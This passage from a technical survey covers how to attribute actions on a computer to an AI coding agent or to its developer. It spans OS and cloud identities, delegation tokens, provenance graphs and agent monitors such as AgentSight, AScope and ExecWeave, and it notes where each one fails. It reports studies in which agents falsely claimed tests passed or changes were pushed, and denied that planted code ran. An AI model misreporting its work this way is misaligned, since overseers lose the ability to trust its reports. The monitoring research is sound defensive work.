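AWS recommends giving each type of agent in its cloud its own role (an identity with a set of permissions), with a name that starts with something like "agent-role" and a tag that marks it as an agent. Company-wide rules then forbid anything with that tag from taking on a role meant for people. AWS warns that the tags don't appear in every log event, so an investigator should search by role name first.

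AWS distinguishes identity separation, where the agent has its own name, from permission separation, where it has only the rights it needs. An agent on a laptop can have the first without the second. If it runs as user 1001 with full access to the developer's files, it can do as much damage as it could under the developer's account, but the log records its actions under user 1001.

Windows has moved in the same direction over the past year, though less far than the announcements might suggest. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) announced a separate standard account for agents that act on a user's behalf. According to Microsoft's support page *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), each agent has its own account and works in a separate Windows session with its own desktop. Microsoft's stated goal is for all of an agent's actions to be "observable and distinguishable from those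 taken by a user". A known fault shows that Windows treats the agent as another user. People who shut down their computer while an agent was active could get a warning that someone else was still using it.

The feature was off by default and still in preview when Microsoft updated the page in December 2025. The first product to use it was Copilot Actions, an assistant for everyday tasks such as organising files. Agents could get access to six of the user's folders, including Documents and Desktop. Developer tools often keep their settings and logins elsewhere in the user's profile, so the arrangement is safer but less convenient for a coding agent.

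Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (June 2026) introduced Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), which let developers confine an agent in several ways. With session isolation, the agent runs under a distinct account, and Windows attributes everything it does to that account. With process isolation, the agent's code runs inside the user's own environment, with limits on the files and websites it can reach. Microsoft recommends process isolation rather than a separate account for coding agents because it is fast, though these are the agents most likely to share a developer's files and commands. GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent for the terminal, has adopted process isolation.

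Millward (2026) reported in *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* that Microsoft made MXC generally available in October 2026. In the announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, the company promised that its identity service, Entra, would "soon" help distinguish agent activity from user activity. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes how this will work for a coding agent. The agent stays in the user's session, and its processes and access tokens "can be tagged for attribution". This is closer to Steele's markers than to a separate account, except that the operating system's maker would control the tags.

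Separate accounts for agents are further along in the cloud. In November, Microsoft (2026) announced that agents from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and other platforms were getting their own Entra identities, with the rollout due to finish in December. It also announced controls that let a security team restrict a risky agent on an employee's computer without cutting off the employee's access.

Microsoft's *Augmenting Delegated Tokens for AI Agent Identity in Teams* (2026), an April draft that the company now keeps as a historical document, gives two reasons for the reluctance to use separate accounts. Setting up a full cloud identity took 10 to 15 minutes, too long for an agent that runs for five. A company's directory holds at most 300,000 entries by default. If 100,000 employees each started three agent sessions a day and each session needed its own identity, the directory would be full after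 one day. Deleted entries continue to count toward the limit for about 30 days.

Faster setup wouldn't solve the third problem. In the draft's example, an employee called Maya wants an agent to read her email and manage her calendar. A separate identity doesn't come with Maya's mailbox or calendar, so the agent needs her access. A coding agent that works with the developer's logins has the same need.

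### When person and agent use each other's accounts

Separate accounts identify the actor only if the developer and the agent each use their own. A developer may switch to the agent's account to fix something, and those commands will be recorded under the agent's user ID. An agent may find the developer's saved password or access key and use it to act as the developer. Shared folders can cause the same problem indirectly, since a script that the agent leaves on the developer's desktop will run under the developer's account if the developer opens it.

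The login user ID can distinguish the agent's processes from those the developer runs under the agent's account, but this depends on how the agent starts. Suppose the agent starts as a system service, so its processes have user ID 1001 and no login ID. If the developer switches to the agent's account with sudo, the resulting processes have user ID 1001 but login ID 1000, which reveals the switch. If the developer instead starts the agent from a shell with sudo, the agent's own processes also have login ID 1000, and these IDs no longer distinguish them from the developer's.

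The login ID doesn't help when the agent uses the developer's access key for an online service, because the service doesn't receive the ID. A local audit log might show that user 1001 read the key file, if an administrator had set a rule to record such reads.

### What a delegation record adds

A token can name both the user and the agent, so that the agent can use Maya's access without appearing to be Maya. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues call this delegation, in contrast to impersonation. In the token format described in Microsoft's *Agent token claims*, one field identifies the subject, whose account the request uses, and another identifies the actor, the application making the request.

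| Situation | Subject | Actor |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acts for a person | The person | The agent |
| The agent acts on its own | The agent | The agent |
| The agent uses a user account created for it | The agent's user account | The agent |

A service has to log both fields, because if it logs only the subject, the first case looks like the person's own work. A subject of type "user" also isn't always a human, since the agent's own user account has that type too.

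Which field identifies the agent and which identifies the person varies by company. In one arrangement that AWS describes, the agent is the subject and the person's name goes in a field called onBehalfOf. In Microsoft's records the person is the subject, so an investigator who merged the two sets and sorted them by subject would get a mix of people and agents.

The April 2026 draft proposed a lighter version for short sessions. Entra would add a mark to Maya's ordinary token showing that an agent was using it, along with a session number and limits such as "read only". Entra would sign these details so the agent program couldn't alter them. At the time, teams were using a label such as "[EntraBot]" at the start of each message, which anyone could type.

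The proposal works only if the agent asks for a token in the recognised way. An agent that found Maya's existing token on the laptop could use it without the mark. The draft's claim that the agent program "cannot lie about what Maya declared" is also too strong. The program turns Maya's wishes into the list of limits before Entra signs it, so the signature would protect the list even if it were wrong.

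Delegation records can show that a person or an administrator gave the agent certain rights, which process records can't. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) explains why this isn't enough. The party that chooses an action, the user who asked for the task, the program that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be different. An agent can hold a valid token and still have no authority for a particular action, such as deleting one file during a general clean-up.

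### The scheduled job and the browser click

All of these methods except the login ID can separate A from B. Events C and D are harder:

| Method | Event A | Event B | Event C | Event D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login user ID | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Ancestry | Developer | Agent | Unknown | Developer |
| Environment marker | No marker | Agent and session | No marker | No marker |
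| Separate account | Developer | Agent | Owner of the scheduled job | Depends on whose browser the agent uses |

In event C, tracing the script's ancestry ends at cron, so the correct answer at that point is "unknown". The login ID is more misleading because it identifies the developer, who may have been asleep when the job ran. Debian's manual lists cron among the programs that should set the login ID, so the job gets the ID of the account that owns it. The agent's marker is missing because cron starts each job with a fresh set of environment variables. Connecting the job to the agent requires a label that stays with the script file.

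When the agent and the developer have separate accounts, a scheduled job runs under the account that scheduled it. The log therefore shows whose account scheduled the script, which an investigator could easily mistake for who wrote it. If the agent scheduled the job, the log shows the agent's account even when a line the developer added caused the damage. A script that the agent wrote but the developer scheduled appears under the developer's account.

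Zaitsev's test gives a definite but wrong answer for event D. The developer opened the browser from the desktop, so under the test the person controls it, although the agent made the click. The test also fails when an agent opens a browser and the person then takes over. It identifies only who launched the browser, and control can pass between the person and the agent many times after that.

Windows session isolation would mostly prevent event D. It keeps the agent away from the user's desktop and input devices, so the agent can't click in the developer's browser. The agent would need its own browser and would have to sign in to the website separately. Microsoft planned to support only sessions without a desktop in the first release, which rules out that kind of work for now.

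A delegation record would help if the agent contacted the website with its own token. In event D, the website receives only the developer's existing login, which does not identify the agent.

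## When person and agent work through the same program

Ancestry, markers and separate accounts attach an identity to a whole process. They don't help when one process does both the developer's work and the agent's, as the browser does in event D. They also don't show which of an agent program's inputs led to a particular action. Both problems arise because a provenance graph represents a process as a single node.

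### How the false links multiply

Suppose an agent program has received three messages from the developer and read 40 files, and it now writes to config.json. Tracing backward from config.json returns all 43 of these inputs, plus the model's replies, as possible causes. Perhaps only one message and two files affected the write, but system calls don't show what a program does with data in its own memory, so the graph has to include every input.

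This problem is called dependency explosion. Li and colleagues calculate that a process with *m* inputs and *n* outputs has up to *m* × *n* possible flows. If the agent program has 43 inputs and writes ten files, there are up to 430 possible links. A recorder that could match inputs to outputs might ideally need only *m* + *n* links, or 53.

The problem is much older than today's agents. *High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition* (Lee, Zhang and Xu, 2013) describes a user who visited 11 websites and received 14 emails in 29 minutes. One email contained a link to a malicious program, which the user downloaded and ran. Tracing back from the program led to Firefox, and from there to 225 network connections, only one of which was the source. The connection closest in time was to Google, so choosing it would have given the wrong answer.

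A command like rm avoids the problem by doing one job and exiting. An agent program keeps running and collecting inputs, often in a process that it shares:

- **Editors.** An agent built into a code editor may write files from the same process that saves the developer's typing.
- **Shared terminals.** If the developer and the agent type into one shell, both delete commands descend from that shell, and the ancestry test that separated event A from event B gives the same answer for both.
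- **Assistant services.** An assistant that runs in the background may answer chats and emails in one process for weeks.
- **Sub-agents.** These may run as parallel tasks inside the main agent's process. Tracing a file that one of them wrote then brings in everything the others had read.

The remedies from intrusion research are much better suited to determining whether a write came from the developer or the agent than to explaining what led the agent to make it.

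### Splitting a process into units of work

Lee and colleagues' remedy, BEEP, relies on a loop common in long-running programs, in which the program waits for an event, handles it and waits again. All 94 long-running programs that Lee and colleagues examined had such a loop. Each pass usually handles one request, email or click. BEEP treats each pass as a separate unit whose outputs depend only on its own inputs, unless there is evidence of a link to another unit.

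BEEP works without the program's source code. It runs the program on typical tasks, 10 to 200 times slower than normal, and looks for outer loops that make system calls to receive inputs or produce outputs. In Firefox, it selects nine of 25,564 loops. It then modifies the program file so that each pass through a selected loop starts with a recognisable dummy system call, which the ordinary audit log records.

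A single pass through a loop may not complete a task. In the Apache web server, one thread accepts a request and puts it in a queue, and another thread takes it out and answers it. BEEP links the two units by recording when they write and read the memory that holds the request. It tracks memory that belongs to one request and ignores memory that many passes of the same loop use, such as a log buffer that every unit updates, because tracking that memory would link all the units together again.

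In the phishing example, BEEP reduced the graph from 354 edges to 23 and still identified the right email and website. Lee and colleagues also traced 100 randomly chosen files from a day's use of a laptop, and BEEP's graphs were 13.5 times smaller on average. The reduction in size doesn't show how many of the removed links were false. A later comparison in *MCI* (Kwon, Wang and colleagues, 2018) put BEEP's false-positive rate at 12.8% and its false-negative rate at 0.3%. All three BEEP researchers also worked on MCI, so these figures don't come from a rival group.

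BEEP works only if someone has prepared the program before the incident. Otherwise the whole process counts as one unit. An agent written in Python could be especially hard to handle, because the program file that BEEP would modify is the Python interpreter. The interpreter's main loop steps through the instructions of whatever program it is running, so passes through that loop may not match the agent's tasks.

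BEEP handles the bash shell and would probably put the two delete commands in a shared terminal into separate units. But each unit would begin with text arriving from the terminal and wouldn't record who typed it.

*ProTracer* (Ma, Zhang and Xu, 2016) keeps BEEP's units but records less. When a unit reads a file or receives data, ProTracer labels the unit with that source, usually without logging anything. When the unit writes a file or sends data, ProTracer logs the event with all the labels the unit has collected so far. Another unit that reads the file picks up the same labels. In tests with five simulated users, ProTracer produced about 13 MB of logs a day, compared with about 1 GB for BEEP.

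ProTracer's traces also matched BEEP's in five staged attacks. In one, an administrator hid illegal files in another user's home directory, which made that user a suspect, but the trace led back to the administrator. An investigator might wrongly attribute an agent's files in the same way, since the owner of a directory didn't necessarily put everything in it.

The labels are only as precise as the units. If ProTracer can't find a program's event loop, it treats the whole run as one unit, and config.json would get labels for all 43 inputs. ProTracer might also save less log space on an agent program than on other programs, because it logs what a program sends and an agent program sends text to the model at every step.

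### Inferring causes from an ordinary log

Units can still contain false links when several inputs pass through the same memory. Kwon and colleagues give the example of an employee who opens three confidential files in the text editor Vim. The employee copies a passage from the second file, then copies one from the third, which replaces it on the clipboard. The employee pastes the passage from the third file into an encrypted file and sends that file out of the company. The only correct link is to the third file, but an ordinary system-call graph links the encrypted file to all three, and BEEP links it to the second and third.

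MCI finds which outputs depend on which inputs by experimenting on a copy of the program, away from the user's computer. It uses an earlier tool, LDX, which runs the program twice in parallel, changes one input in the second run and checks which outputs differ. MCI turns the results into models, which are short sequences of system calls with the real dependencies marked. It then looks for these sequences in an ordinary audit log and fills in the dependencies. The user's computer needs no changes beyond turning on the log. *Accurate, Low Cost and Instrumentation-Free* (2015) had already used models of programs to split Windows logs into units without modifying the programs.

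Kwon and colleagues tested MCI on a week's log of 3.7 billion events. They measured no errors for most programs, but Firefox had a false-positive rate of 8.3% and a false-negative rate of 3.2%. They used LDX both to build the models and to decide which links were correct, so the test couldn't reveal LDX's mistakes. Analysing the log took about four days, which may be acceptable after a serious incident but is too slow for raising an alarm.

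The method depends on having a model for whatever the program did. It can also find several matches for one model. For example, if a program reads three files and writes three others, the system calls alone may not show which read goes with which write.

An agent program would make this worse. It might read a file, send text to the model, receive a reply and start a command, in the same order regardless of which file influenced the command. The experiment with two runs is also less reliable, because a model's answers vary even when the input stays the same. A changed output might therefore have nothing to do with the changed input.

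### Tool calls and the model's context

An agent program already divides its work into tool calls, so nobody has to search its machine code for loops. If it marked the start and end of each call in the system log, an investigator could see which call wrote config.json. *autoMPI* (Alhanahnah, Ma and colleagues, 2022) aims to automate a more general version of this approach, which uses variables and data structures in a program's code to identify its high-level tasks. For an agent, those tasks could be tool calls, user requests or the work of separate sub-agents.

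In an editor, this would often be enough to separate the two parties, since a write belongs to the agent if it began with a tool call and to the developer if it began with the developer's typing. Some writes belong to both, as when the agent changes the text of an open file and the developer then saves it. BEEP allows for this in Vim by linking units that use the same text buffer. A good trace of such a write would therefore lead to both parties rather than force a choice between them.

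Tool calls are much less useful for finding out what led the agent to act. The model chooses each step using its context, the text it receives with each request, which normally includes the developer's messages, the model's earlier replies and the results of earlier tool calls. If the agent read a README in its second tool call, that text may still be in the context when the model chooses its fiftieth call.

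Suppose the context still holds all three messages and all 40 files when the agent writes config.json. If the whole process is one unit, the graph links the write to all 43 inputs. If each tool call is a unit, the graph may link it to none of them, because a call that only writes a file doesn't need to read one. The new text came from the model's reply, which could have depended on any or all of the 43 inputs. By contrast, Vim's clipboard held only the last passage copied, so there was one correct source to find.

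BEEP's rule about shared memory could hide this influence. An agent program may read and extend the same list of messages on every pass through its main loop. BEEP would probably discard the link between passes, because the list resembles Apache's log buffer. Discarding the link makes sense for Apache, since the log buffer doesn't normally affect how the server answers the next request. In an agent, however, the message list is the main way that earlier steps affect later ones.

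The network connection to the model could restore the link by accident. Lee and colleagues' tracing algorithm includes earlier units that used the same connection. If the agent program keeps one connection open, the trace includes all the earlier steps that used it. If the program opens a new connection for each request, those links disappear, even though the model could have received exactly the same text.

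A cautious recorder could pass the labels of everything in the context to every later tool call. Hossain and colleagues use a similar default in SLEUTH and accept that it can mark too much, because they don't want to miss an attack. That is reasonable for raising alarms, but here it would bring back all 43 candidates.

Saving the exact text of each request to the model would help more. An investigator could then rule out direct influence from any file that was not in the context when the model chose the action. Such a file might still have influenced the action indirectly, for example through a summary the agent program made to shorten a long conversation.

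An empty context provides a cleaner break than a new tool call. If a sub-agent starts with only a written task and returns only a short report, an investigator can read both and see what passed between it and the main agent, even if they share a process. The investigator would still need to check any files both agents used. A new prompt in an existing conversation doesn't provide the same break, because the model may still be using text it received earlier. AgentLoupe gives each prompt a new label, which helps connect actions with requests but doesn't rule out the influence of that earlier text.

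### Linking clicks to system events

In programs with windows and buttons, much of the activity follows a click or a keystroke. *UISCOPE* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses this to split a program's work without modifying the program. It combines the built-in Windows event log with information from the Windows accessibility service, such as which button someone pressed and what was on the page.

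UIScope attributes each new file access or connection to the interface event that came just before it. A long download can continue after the user has moved on to something else, so UIScope attributes later traffic on a connection to whatever was active when the connection opened.

Yang and colleagues give the example of Bob, an office worker whose bank account was used to send money to an attacker. Bob had clicked a "Get iPad" button on a malicious page, but an invisible "Transfer" button lay on top of it. The system log shows the transfer but not whether Bob intended it. UIScope's record includes both buttons and shows that they were in the same position, which is good evidence of a trick. Few other system records provide this much evidence of what a person meant to do.

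In tests on 12 programs with little background activity, UIScope matched 99.97% of system events to the right interface event. For Chrome, the figure ranged from 86.6% to 96.2% and was generally lower when more websites were open. Many of the errors came from connections that pages opened in the background, such as those for loading advertisements. Yang and colleagues consider such errors tolerable because they only leave unnecessary items in an attack graph, but the errors would matter more in a dispute over who clicked a button.

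UIScope also assumes that only one human action happens at a time and that the next changes on the screen are a response to it. This is reasonable for one person with one mouse, but it fails when an agent is working in the same browser.

### Event D, step by step

Suppose that the developer is using another tab when the agent clicks a button in the same browser:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | The developer opens the project's website |
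| 2 | The browser connects to the website and loads the page |
| 3 | The agent program tells the browser to click "Delete" |
| 4 | The browser registers the click |
| 5 | The developer clicks a headline in another tab |
| 6 | The browser sends the deletion request over the connection it opened at time 2 |

An ordinary provenance graph links the request at time 6 to everything the browser had received by then, and ancestry still points to the developer.

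BEEP could do better if someone had prepared the browser in advance. It would probably link the request to the click at time 4 and leave out the other tab. Whether the trace then reached the agent would depend on how the instruction at time 3 arrived. If the agent program sent it over a local connection, that connection would be one of the unit's inputs and lead back to the agent program. If the agent simulated a mouse click through the operating system, the unit might begin with what looked like an ordinary click.

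MCI models clicking a link in Firefox as a sequence of nine system calls. A similar model might connect the click on "Delete" with the request, but it would fit the click whether the user or the agent made it.

UIScope would probably get this case wrong. The request uses the connection from time 2, so UIScope would attribute it to the page the developer had opened and leave the agent's click out of the explanation. If the browser had instead opened a new connection at time 6, UIScope would have attributed the request to the latest interface event, the developer's click on the headline. An investigator could blame the developer in both cases.

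UIScope doesn't record whether a person or a program made a click, so better timing wouldn't solve the problem. Telling real input from generated input requires other evidence. In their accuracy tests, Yang and colleagues used automation software to operate the programs, and UIScope processed the software's actions as it would a user's.

To attribute event D to the agent, an investigator needs a record of the instruction at time 3 as well as a link between the click and the request. Without that record, the investigator can identify the browser as the executor but has to list the initiator as "unknown". If the agent is a browser extension, the instruction may never pass between processes, and the investigator would need the extension's own log to find it.

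## Matching the model's output to system events

The missing instruction in event D began as text in a model's reply. Several recent systems collect such text and match it with the events the kernel recorded. A good match would link the deletion of src/draft.txt to the specific reply containing the instruction. Process ancestry can't do this, because the agent program is the ancestor of every command it runs.

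### What the agent reports and what the machine observes

A tool call records the requested action, and a process record shows what the computer did. Wong and Chen call the difference the "semantic-runtime observability gap". Either record can exist without the other. For example, the developer may refuse permission for a tool call, so no process starts, or a script may start further processes that have no tool calls of their own.

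Even when the model's output and a system event are both recorded, the two records may not describe the same action. A connection to a server doesn't show which of the agent's actions caused it. An agent program can report a file's contents even if nothing read the file from disk at that moment.

The summary that an agent writes at the end of a task is weaker evidence than either record. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compares such summaries with the session logs. One agent reported "All tests pass" when the only commands it had run in the session were text searches. Another reported that it had pushed its changes to a remote server, but its log contained no push. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Tang and colleagues in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the misalignment episodes found across 20,574 coding sessions.

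*Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) compares agents' reports with independent logs. In module shadowing, a planted file has the same name as a library, so a program loads the file instead. The planted code ran in 62 trials, and the agents' final reports mentioned the problem in only 13. Three of those 13 reports denied that the code had run, although the logs recorded 2, 6 and 19 executions. The files left on the disk could also be misleading, because some agents had deleted or overwritten the file that the planted code created.

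Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, suggest labelling each link in an agent's record by its origin. A link is instrumented if the running software emits it, inferred if a person or model works it out afterwards, and declared if the agent itself states it. They consider declared links, which include a model's stated reasons, the weakest, because a model may cite a file it didn't use or use one it never mentions. They also don't accept one event following another as evidence that the second depended on the first. A match between a tool call and a process is normally an inferred link, so its value depends on the rule that produced it.

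### Commands that change on the way

The text of a tool call passes through several programs before it takes effect, and any of them can alter it. In *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 47,828 shell calls from the everyday work of six developers on Windows. They replayed the recorded calls along the same route, with a harmless program at the end that reported what it received.

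Claude Code's Bash tool altered 12.0% of the 7,491 Bash calls that contained pairs of backslashes, embedded blocks of text or at least 1,000 characters. It altered no others, so the overall rate was about 2.8% of 32,259 calls. When the tool merged backslashes, the wrong action ran without any reported error 80.7% of the time. Whether commands change depends heavily on how the agent program starts the shell. On Linux, all commands that agent programs passed to the shell as a single argument arrived intact, including 161,214 from Codex.

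Matching tool calls to processes by their exact text is risky. A tool call and the process it started may differ because something altered the command, or they may differ harmlessly because two spellings can mean the same thing to a shell. Exact text comparison wrongly marked 15 of 35 equivalent pairs as changed.

If a command changes on its way from the model to the computer, the computer carries out a different action from the one the model chose, which complicates the question of who chose it. Yang and colleagues checked 102 failed calls and found that the route between the model and the computer had caused 56 of them. A language model that judged the same failures from the agent's log alone attributed 97 to the agent's model.

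### AgentSight: reading replies from outside the agent

AgentSight, the system by Zheng and colleagues, collects both records without the agent program's help:

1. **Read the model traffic.** Agent programs encrypt what they send to the model's server, so a network recorder captures only scrambled data. AgentSight attaches eBPF programs to SSL_write and SSL_read, the functions in the encryption library that send and receive data. They copy each request just before encryption and each reply just after decryption.
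2. **Track the agent's descendants.** Other eBPF programs record new processes, opened files and network connections. A filter in the kernel keeps only the events of the agent program and the processes that descend from it.
3. **Join the two.** AgentSight links a reply to later events by ancestry, by time and by matching arguments.
4. **Interpret the result.** A second language model reads the joined trace and judges whether it looks like an attack or a fault.

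The signals in step 3 provide different kinds of evidence. Ancestry separates the agent's processes from most of the developer's, but it doesn't show which reply led to which process. To narrow this down by time, AgentSight looks for events within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a reply. Argument matching checks whether a file name, web address or command from the reply appears in the system calls that follow. A match on a long, unusual path is good evidence, but "draft.txt" could refer to several files. Bao and colleagues object that similar text can only suggest that two records concern the same file.

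The time window suits an agent that acts immediately. If a developer using Claude Code's manual mode took five seconds to approve a deletion, a window that opened with the reply would already have closed. Ancestry and arguments might still give the right answer, but Zheng and colleagues don't explain what AgentSight does when its signals conflict. They write that the signals together "definitively establish causal relationships", but when they explain the implementation, they more accurately describe the same step as heuristic linking. Jobs that start hours later, as in event C, fall outside both the window and the process tree.

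Step 1 also depends on finding the encryption code. According to the current documentation from Zheng and colleagues, Claude Code and Gemini CLI contain their own copies of the encryption library, so AgentSight has to find the functions inside each program. It can't read the code editor Cursor's traffic this way, so it uses Cursor's saved session files instead. It also relies on agents' session files on Windows and macOS. This is a sensible fallback for debugging, but the agent program writes these files, so the record of what the model asked for is no longer independent of the program.

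Zheng and colleagues present three case studies. In one, the prompt-injection test described earlier, AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37, which covered the attack from the first web request to the transfer of the account list. The second model gave the trace a high-confidence attack score because the actions didn't fit the task of building a C project.

In the second case, a research agent kept calling a search tool with the same incorrect arguments, and the second model correctly identified the loop. In the third, six Claude Code sub-agents worked on one software project, and a trace of 3,153 merged events showed them waiting for files that others had locked.

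These cases show that AgentSight can collect both kinds of record from real agents and turn them into a readable account, but not how often its links are right. Merging 521 events into 37 makes the trace about 14 times shorter, but the shorter trace can still contain wrong links. Zheng and colleagues didn't check the links against a known answer in any of the cases, and no case mixed a person's commands with the agent's. The six sub-agents would have been a good test of whether AgentSight attributes one agent's action to another, but the researchers used them to study delays.

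### Graphs that include the agents

Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Semantic Flow Reconstruction for Attack Detection in Agentic Systems*, include agents as nodes in the provenance graph. Each edge in their system, AScope, is a tuple (*l*, *s*, *r*, *o*, *t*), meaning that subject *s* did *r* to object *o* at time *t*. The first element, *l*, identifies whether the record came from the application or the operating system. One agent can call another, an agent can start a process, and the process can read a file or send data. A path can therefore run from a malicious email, through two agents, to a network connection.

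Attribution depends on the edge from an agent to a process. AScope creates this edge by aligning the two logs in time and converting the names in them to a common form. It then scores paths by how sensitive their data is and how risky their operations are. A language model checks the highest-scoring paths for departures from the user's request, leaks of sensitive data and unauthorised privilege changes.

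The main test used ten staged attacks on teams of agents, with about 2,000 log entries per attack. People had marked 72 malicious nodes and 23 attack paths in the logs. AScope found 55 of the nodes and wrongly flagged two others, for an F1 score of 85.3%. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of targets found. AScope also recovered 13 of the 23 complete paths and reported three false ones, for an F1 of 66.7%.

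The baselines did much worse at finding the nodes. The same language model scored 21.9% when given the raw logs without a graph. Qwen3Guard, a model that screens text for unsafe content, scored 35.8%, and G-SafeGuard, which detects suspicious messages between agents, scored 9.5%. The comparison with the raw logs is the most informative because it isolates the benefit of the graph. The other two tools were designed for conversations, so their low scores on processes and network events aren't surprising.

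A larger test used 645 recorded runs from AgentDojo, a public collection of prompt-injection attacks on agents. AScope and a rival called AlignmentCheck each caught 284 of the 288 successful attacks, but AScope also flagged 22.7% of the other runs, compared with 9.8% for AlignmentCheck. The runs contain no operating-system events, so this test did not measure how well AScope matches tool calls to processes.

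All these scores measure attack detection, not attribution. AScope could flag a malicious shell, connect it to the wrong agent and still get full credit for the node. The path score comes closer to measuring attribution, because a complete path has to include the right steps between the injected text and its effect. But Cai and colleagues don't count wrong links between agents and processes separately. They say AScope missed some paths because it merges routes that share a node. This merging may be harmless when raising an alarm, but it could hide which of two agents acted.

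### ExecWeave: linking only when one process fits

ExecWeave, which Wong and Chen released in October 2026, requires evidence for a match between the model's output and system events. It stores the agent's reports and the system observations in separate files. An optional component then tries to link commands to processes.

Let *S* be the commands that the agent reported and *R* the processes that the monitor observed. The component is a function *φ* from *S* to *R* ∪ {⊥}, where ⊥ means "unknown". For a command *s*, let *K*(*s*) be the set of observed processes that fit it. Then:

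- *φ*(*s*) = *r* if *K*(*s*) = {*r*}, so that exactly one process fits.
- *φ*(*s*) = ⊥ if no process fits, or if more than one does.

Wong and Chen call this a partial mapping because some commands map to no process. To build *K*(*s*), the component searches forward from the time of the tool call. It stops after three seconds, when the tool call succeeds or fails, or when the agent reports another command, whichever comes first. A process fits if it has the same program name or the same arguments as the command, so a different program with the same arguments can also fit.

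Each link gets a score between 0.80 and 0.95, but the score isn't a probability and is never used to choose between two candidates. The component skips some commands that combine several steps with shell syntax, because it can't extract a single program name from them. It also has nothing to match when the agent program edits a file itself, since no new process starts.

ExecWeave grades the evidence for each finding:

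| Grade | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A | The monitor recorded a system call and identified the process that made it |
| B | The monitor found the process in a periodic sample |
| C | The event happened during the session, but the monitor can't show what caused it |
| D | ExecWeave inferred the link |
| U | The evidence is missing or ExecWeave can't classify it |

A finding gets the lowest grade among the links it depends on. If ExecWeave records rm 302 deleting src/draft.txt through a system call, the link from rm 302 to the file gets an A. The link from the tool call to rm 302 is an inference, so it gets a D, and so does the conclusion that the tool call deleted the file. This prevents a strong record of the deletion from making the attribution look stronger than it is. The grades don't measure how harmful an action was or whether the program that supplied the record was trustworthy.

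Wong and Chen tested the component on artificial event logs with known correct answers. In the ambiguous cases where the component abstained, a variant that always chose the process closest in time made false links.

The false match mentioned earlier came from a negative control, a test designed to reveal a method's errors. Wong and Chen removed the true process from the log and left one look-alike, and the component linked the command to the look-alike. They call this error false uniqueness. It could also happen in actual use, because ExecWeave's portable monitor works by sampling and misses many short commands.

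A much simpler rule, which linked a command only if exactly one process had the right program path, did as well on all the test cases, so Wong and Chen don't claim that their fuller matching is more accurate. The tests support abstaining when the evidence is ambiguous, but they don't measure how often errors would occur in real work.

The one test with a real agent framework covered a different kind of link, between agents and processes. It produced three links, all correct. But they all led to the same framework process, so they wouldn't have been enough to assign a later action by that process to one agent.

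### Two deletions in the same second

Suppose events A and B happen almost together. The developer and the agent run the same command, "rm draft.txt", in different folders:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 ms | A reply from the model asks the agent program to run "rm draft.txt" in src |
| 120 ms | The developer's shell starts rm 301 in docs (event A) |
| 180 ms | The agent program starts rm 302 in src (event B) |

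Matching by time alone gives the wrong answer because rm 301 started sooner after the reply. The command text doesn't help because it is the same for both. The folder would identify the right match if the monitor recorded it.

AgentSight should get this case right. Its filter discards rm 301, which doesn't descend from the agent program, leaving rm 302 as the only candidate. ExecWeave should also succeed if it monitors only the agent program and its descendants. But AgentSight would have no record of event A, and the missing record wouldn't prove that the developer had deleted docs/draft.txt. A system service could have deleted it, or a job that the agent had scheduled earlier.

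The case is harder when the monitor covers both parties, for instance because someone started it around a terminal program that contains both shells. The result then depends on which processes the monitor catches:

| Processes observed | Closest in time | ExecWeave's rule |
|---|---|---|
| rm 301 and rm 302 | rm 301 (wrong) | Unknown |
| rm 302 only | rm 302 (right) | rm 302 (right) |
| rm 301 only | rm 301 (wrong) | rm 301 (wrong) |
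| Neither | No link | Unknown |

In the third row, ExecWeave's rule attributes the developer's deletion to the agent. The investigator cannot tell from the record that this is wrong, because the second and third rows both show a single matching process.

A short calculation shows how much this matters. Let *d* be the chance that the monitor catches any one short process, and *r* the chance that a look-alike runs during the search window. Assume that the agent's command always runs and that the monitor catches or misses each process independently. The rule makes a correct link with probability *d*(1 − *rd*) and a wrong one with probability (1 − *d*)*rd*. The share of links that are wrong is therefore:

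(1 − *d*)*r* / (1 + *r* − 2*rd*)

If look-alikes run 20% of the time and the monitor catches 90% of processes, 2.4% of the links are wrong. If it catches only half, 10% are wrong, which is too many for the earlier example, where an accusation required more than 95% certainty. If the investigator already knows that a look-alike ran, as in events A and B, half the links are wrong for any monitor that sometimes misses a process. A better monitor then makes fewer links, but the same share are wrong.

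The agent's command might also never have run. Suppose the agent asks to delete a file, and the developer refuses but then types the same command in another window. The tool call matches the process exactly, even though the developer deleted the file. Process ancestry would show this if the agent and the developer used separate shells. ExecWeave would also avoid attributing the deletion to the agent if the agent program reported the refusal as a failed tool call before the developer's command started, because that would end the search for a match.

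If the developer and the agent share one shell, both commands have the same process ancestry. AgentSight could then match only on time and text, and both processes would fit. ExecWeave would abstain if it had recorded both. Abstaining is better, but the investigator would know no more than the audit log had already shown.

### Passing an identifier instead of guessing

An agent program could avoid most of this guesswork by giving each tool call its own identifier and passing that identifier to the command the call starts. Software that follows a request across several programs already does this. For example, according to Anthropic's documentation, when another application starts Claude Code through the company's software kit, the kit puts a trace identifier in Claude Code's environment. The identifier links the two programs' records exactly, even when many other events happen in the same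 second.

If each tool call had an identifier, rm 302 would carry the identifier of the call that started it, and rm 301 would carry none. The identifier would work like the session markers described earlier, and sudo could remove it too, but it would identify a single tool call rather than a whole conversation.

According to Anthropic, Claude Code doesn't pass its telemetry settings to the commands it runs, so a program that produces its own trace may need its own settings to send it to the same place. Wong and Chen note that a shared identifier shows only that two records concern the same request, not that one event caused the other. When the agent program edits a file itself, it starts no new process to carry the identifier, so the link depends on the agent program's own log.

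## Labels that follow the agent's actions through files, processes and sockets

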